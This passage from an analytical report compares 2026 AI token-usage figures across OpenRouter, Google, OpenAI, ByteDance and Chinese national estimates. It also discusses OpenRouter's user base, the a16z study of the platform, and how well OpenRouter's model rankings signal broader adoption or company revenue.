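The newest published figures come from different months and cover different things. Google's API figure is from Alphabet's quarterly results on 28 October, which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The figures for OpenAI and for all of Google's products come from 虎嗅网. ByteDance's figure comes from 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*.

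There are two competing totals for China. One is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, as reported in 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). The other is from CCID, a research institute under China's industry ministry, as reported in IT之家's *我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

| Source of the tokens | Date | What the total includes | As published | Tokens per day |
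|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 19–25 October | Requests through OpenRouter, except private ones | 188 trillion a week | 27 trillion |
| Google, API | October | Developers' use of Google's models | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion |
| Google, all products | May | API and Google's own products | 3,200 trillion a month | 107 trillion |
| OpenAI, API | April | Developers' use only, without ChatGPT | over 15 billion a minute | 22 trillion |
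| ByteDance | June | Its Doubao models, probably including its own apps | over 180 trillion a day | 180 trillion |
| China (CAICT) | June | Domestic use, scope unclear | about 500 trillion a day | 500 trillion |
| China (CCID) | June | Domestic use, scope unclear | over 175 trillion a day | 175 trillion |

The two Google rows show how much the total depends on what is counted. In May, Google's API processed about 27 trillion tokens a day, a quarter of the 107 trillion for all its products. 虎嗅网 suspects that ByteDance's 180 trillion also covers more than API use and should be compared with Google's 107 trillion rather than with an API figure.

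The figures in 证券时报 support that suspicion. China's public clouds processed 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, so Volcano Engine's share comes to about 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance's total for all Doubao use has grown more than tenfold in a year, which implies it was somewhat less than 18 trillion a day in June 2025. Public cloud sales seem to explain only a small part of that total, and the rest presumably came from ByteDance's own apps.

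CAICT's total for China is nearly three times CCID's for the same month. CCID's national total is lower than ByteDance's figure for itself, so CCID and ByteDance can't be using the same definition.

The growth behind the higher figure is also hard to believe. 虎嗅网 gives 140 trillion tokens a day for China at the end of March and 500 trillion at the end of June. ByteDance's count rose from 120 trillion at the start of April to 180 trillion in June, according to National Business Daily. Everyone else in China would have had to grow from about 20 trillion to 320 trillion, or sixteenfold, in one quarter. More likely, the later figure covers more kinds of use.

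These totals still give a rough ceiling on OpenRouter's share. Google's 107 trillion, OpenAI's 22 trillion, ByteDance's 180 trillion and OpenRouter's 27 trillion add up to 336 trillion tokens a day, of which OpenRouter's share is 8 percent. Replacing ByteDance's figure with CAICT's 500 trillion lowers that share to 4 percent. The sum counts some tokens twice because OpenRouter passes some requests on to Google and OpenAI, but this changes the result little.

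OpenRouter's real share must be lower than this method suggests, because the sum leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic's direct customers and all models run on private machines, and the other companies' figures are four to six months older than OpenRouter's. V4.1-Flash-1017's 4.8 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter would be around 1 percent of the world total, not counting its use elsewhere.

OpenRouter's share has been rising fast, though. In the week to 2 August it processed 56.8 trillion tokens, or 8 trillion a day, about a quarter of the 32 trillion a day that Google had last reported for its API. By late October OpenRouter's traffic had more than tripled and was 58 percent of that on Google's API, which according to Rijo had grown 40 percent over three months. A 15 percent rise in one week on OpenRouter is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI use is growing in general.

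### One day on OpenCode

A single popular tool can add a large amount of AI use outside OpenRouter. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that also sells access to models, reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash had processed 8 trillion tokens on its platform on 1 August. According to 界面新闻, 5 trillion came from free trials and 3 trillion from paying developers.

| V4 Flash traffic | Period | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
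| OpenCode, free | 1 August | 5 trillion |
| OpenCode, paid | 1 August | 3 trillion |
| OpenRouter, top-ranked V4 Flash entry | 27 July–2 August | 7.22 trillion |
| OpenRouter, all models | 27 July–2 August | 56.8 trillion |

OpenCode processed more V4 Flash tokens in one day than OpenRouter did for its top-ranked entry in a week. That one-day total also matched OpenRouter's daily average for all models combined. Some of the tokens came from free trials, but the paid tokens alone were about three times the top-ranked entry's daily average of one trillion.

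The comparison slightly understates OpenRouter's usage, because its 7.22 trillion covers only the older preview version and DeepSeek had released V4-Flash-0731 the day before. The new version's later growth rate implies that it added about 1.3 trillion by the end of that week, for a combined total of roughly 8.5 trillion. OpenCode did not say which version its users were calling.

OpenCode's V4 Flash traffic had also just jumped sharply, so multiplying its daily figure by seven would probably give a weekly total that is far too high. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash tops OpenRouter weekly ranking with 7.22 trillion tokens* (2026) adds that neither platform's number represents DeepSeek's worldwide use.

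Later previews had the same pattern. OpenRouter handled little more than a quarter of the tokens that MiniMax claimed for Space Bunny. When Z.ai tested GLM 5.3 Flash anonymously in August, the model used more than 23 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in under a week, a fifth of the platform's traffic. 虎嗅网 reported that 100 trillion tokens a day were available for testing the model on OpenCode, which was several times what OpenRouter was processing for all its models.

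### Who uses OpenRouter

The best description of OpenRouter's users is a study that staff from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z wrote together at the end of 2025. It reports millions of developers and other users, with more than half of usage from outside the United States. By billing address, North America accounted for less than half of spending for most of the study period, while Asia's share rose from about 13 percent to 31 percent.

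Most of the text was in English all the same:

| Language of the prompt | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| English | 82.9% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 5.0% |
| Russian | 2.5% |
| Spanish | 1.4% |
| Thai | 1.0% |
| Other | 7.3% |

If that mix still holds, Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter does not come mainly from people writing in Chinese. Developers in China can buy DeepSeek's or ByteDance's models directly, and those tokens would be counted in the national totals instead.

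By September 2026, at least nine of the ten most-used apps on OpenRouter were agents, most of them for programming. Agents use so many tokens that people who run them have good reason to care about price. A large company with a fixed contract, a security review and one approved model has less reason to use OpenRouter, so the service probably attracts more than its share of people who like to compare models and switch between them.

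OpenRouter users do switch between models. a16z measured how many users of a model came back in later months, and even the most loyal groups it found, early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, had shrunk to about 40 percent of their original size by the fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, which a16z attributes to their having tried the alternatives. Rankings can change even faster. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 led OpenRouter in the week of 20 to 26 July with 10.5 trillion tokens, but its weekly total had fallen to 5.1 trillion by 5 August.

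The evidence on price is more mixed. a16z compared price and use across models and found almost no relationship. A 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. At that rate, a model at half the price would have about 4 or 5 percent more traffic. But many cheap models are cheap because they are weak, so the comparison doesn't show how users react when a good model gets cheaper.

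OpenAI's price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna at the end of July comes closer to testing that. By 5 August, Luna's weekly tokens on OpenRouter had risen 738 percent, to 2.99 trillion. Other factors may have contributed, but such a large jump seems unlikely if users barely notice price.

### What the 2025 study found

a16z's main analysis runs from November 2024 to November 2025 and covers more than 100 trillion tokens, an amount OpenRouter now processes in under four days. The researchers worked with records of each request, such as its time, model, provider and number of tokens, and had no access to the text itself. To find out what people were doing, they relied on OpenRouter, which ran a random 0.25 percent of prompts and replies through a Google classifier and passed on only the resulting categories.

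The classifier used at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. In an agent's request, those characters are usually standing instructions, so the classifier may often have identified the agent rather than the task.

The study found a very different platform from today's:

- Open-weight models of all countries had only about a third of tokens by late 2025.
- Roleplay, meaning interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 percent of the tokens that went to open-weight models.
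- Programming grew from about 11 percent of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. The starting figure is shaky, because consistent labels only began in May.
- Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often accounted for more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, and programming for only a small part.

Less than a year later, agents sent most of V4.1-Flash's traffic. So DeepSeek ranked near the top of the 2025 figures and first in October 2026 for largely different kinds of work, and probably with different users.

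a16z calls OpenRouter a representative view of how people use language models around the world. Its own list of limitations makes that hard to accept, since it concedes that use inside large companies, on local machines and in closed internal systems lies outside the data. The study is better evidence about OpenRouter's customers than about AI users at large.

### The ranking as an early indicator

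The argument for watching the ranking is that developers can try a new model on OpenRouter the day it comes out, while a large company may need months to approve it. If the model is good value, its success should therefore appear in the ranking before it appears in company accounts. The ranking also records which models developers use, rather than which they say they like in surveys, and developers pay to use most of these models.

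MiniMax is the best example of an OpenRouter ranking that correctly signalled a company's growth. Its M2.5 model led OpenRouter in February 2026, when the company's annual recurring revenue (yearly income from continuing customers at the current rate) was about $150 million. By August that revenue was over $800 million, and the company's token use in July was 20 times January's, according to 虎嗅网.

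They would have overestimated MiniMax's revenue, though. 20 times the tokens brought in only about five times the revenue, so the company was earning roughly a quarter as much per token as before, although 虎嗅网 says tokens and revenue rose almost in step. One success is also weak support for a general rule, since other popular models, such as Meituan's LongCat-2.0, soon dropped out of the ranking.

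OpenCode's figures also show V4 Flash surging in the same week that it led OpenRouter, which is some evidence that the ranking reflects coding-agent users beyond OpenRouter's own customers. It is not a very independent check, because the two services attract similar people.

The ranking is a much less reliable guide to companies that mostly sell directly to customers. Google had one model in OpenRouter's top ten in mid-September, Gemini 3.8 Flash in tenth place with 2.43 trillion tokens a week, and none in late October. Judged by the ranking alone, Google was in decline, but over roughly the same months its API traffic grew by 40 percent and ended up well above OpenRouter's entire total. The ranking also didn't show ByteDance's growth to 180 trillion tokens a day.

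While Chinese models led OpenRouter's country totals, American companies had much higher revenue. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI had annual recurring revenue of over $40 billion at the end of July and Anthropic about $65 billion, compared with about $4 billion for ByteDance's AI models and $1 billion for Z.ai. Part of the gap comes from price, since CAICT's standardised average price for foreign models released this year was 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese average of 13.46 yuan. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much people use a model, but it shows that American companies had not lost their paying customers.

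The most useful check on V4.1-Flash's rise would be the number of tokens that DeepSeek processes for its direct customers. If that number also jumped in late October, the rise on OpenRouter would be part of a wider move to the model. If it stayed flat, the rise would look more like a change among a few agent apps and their users.
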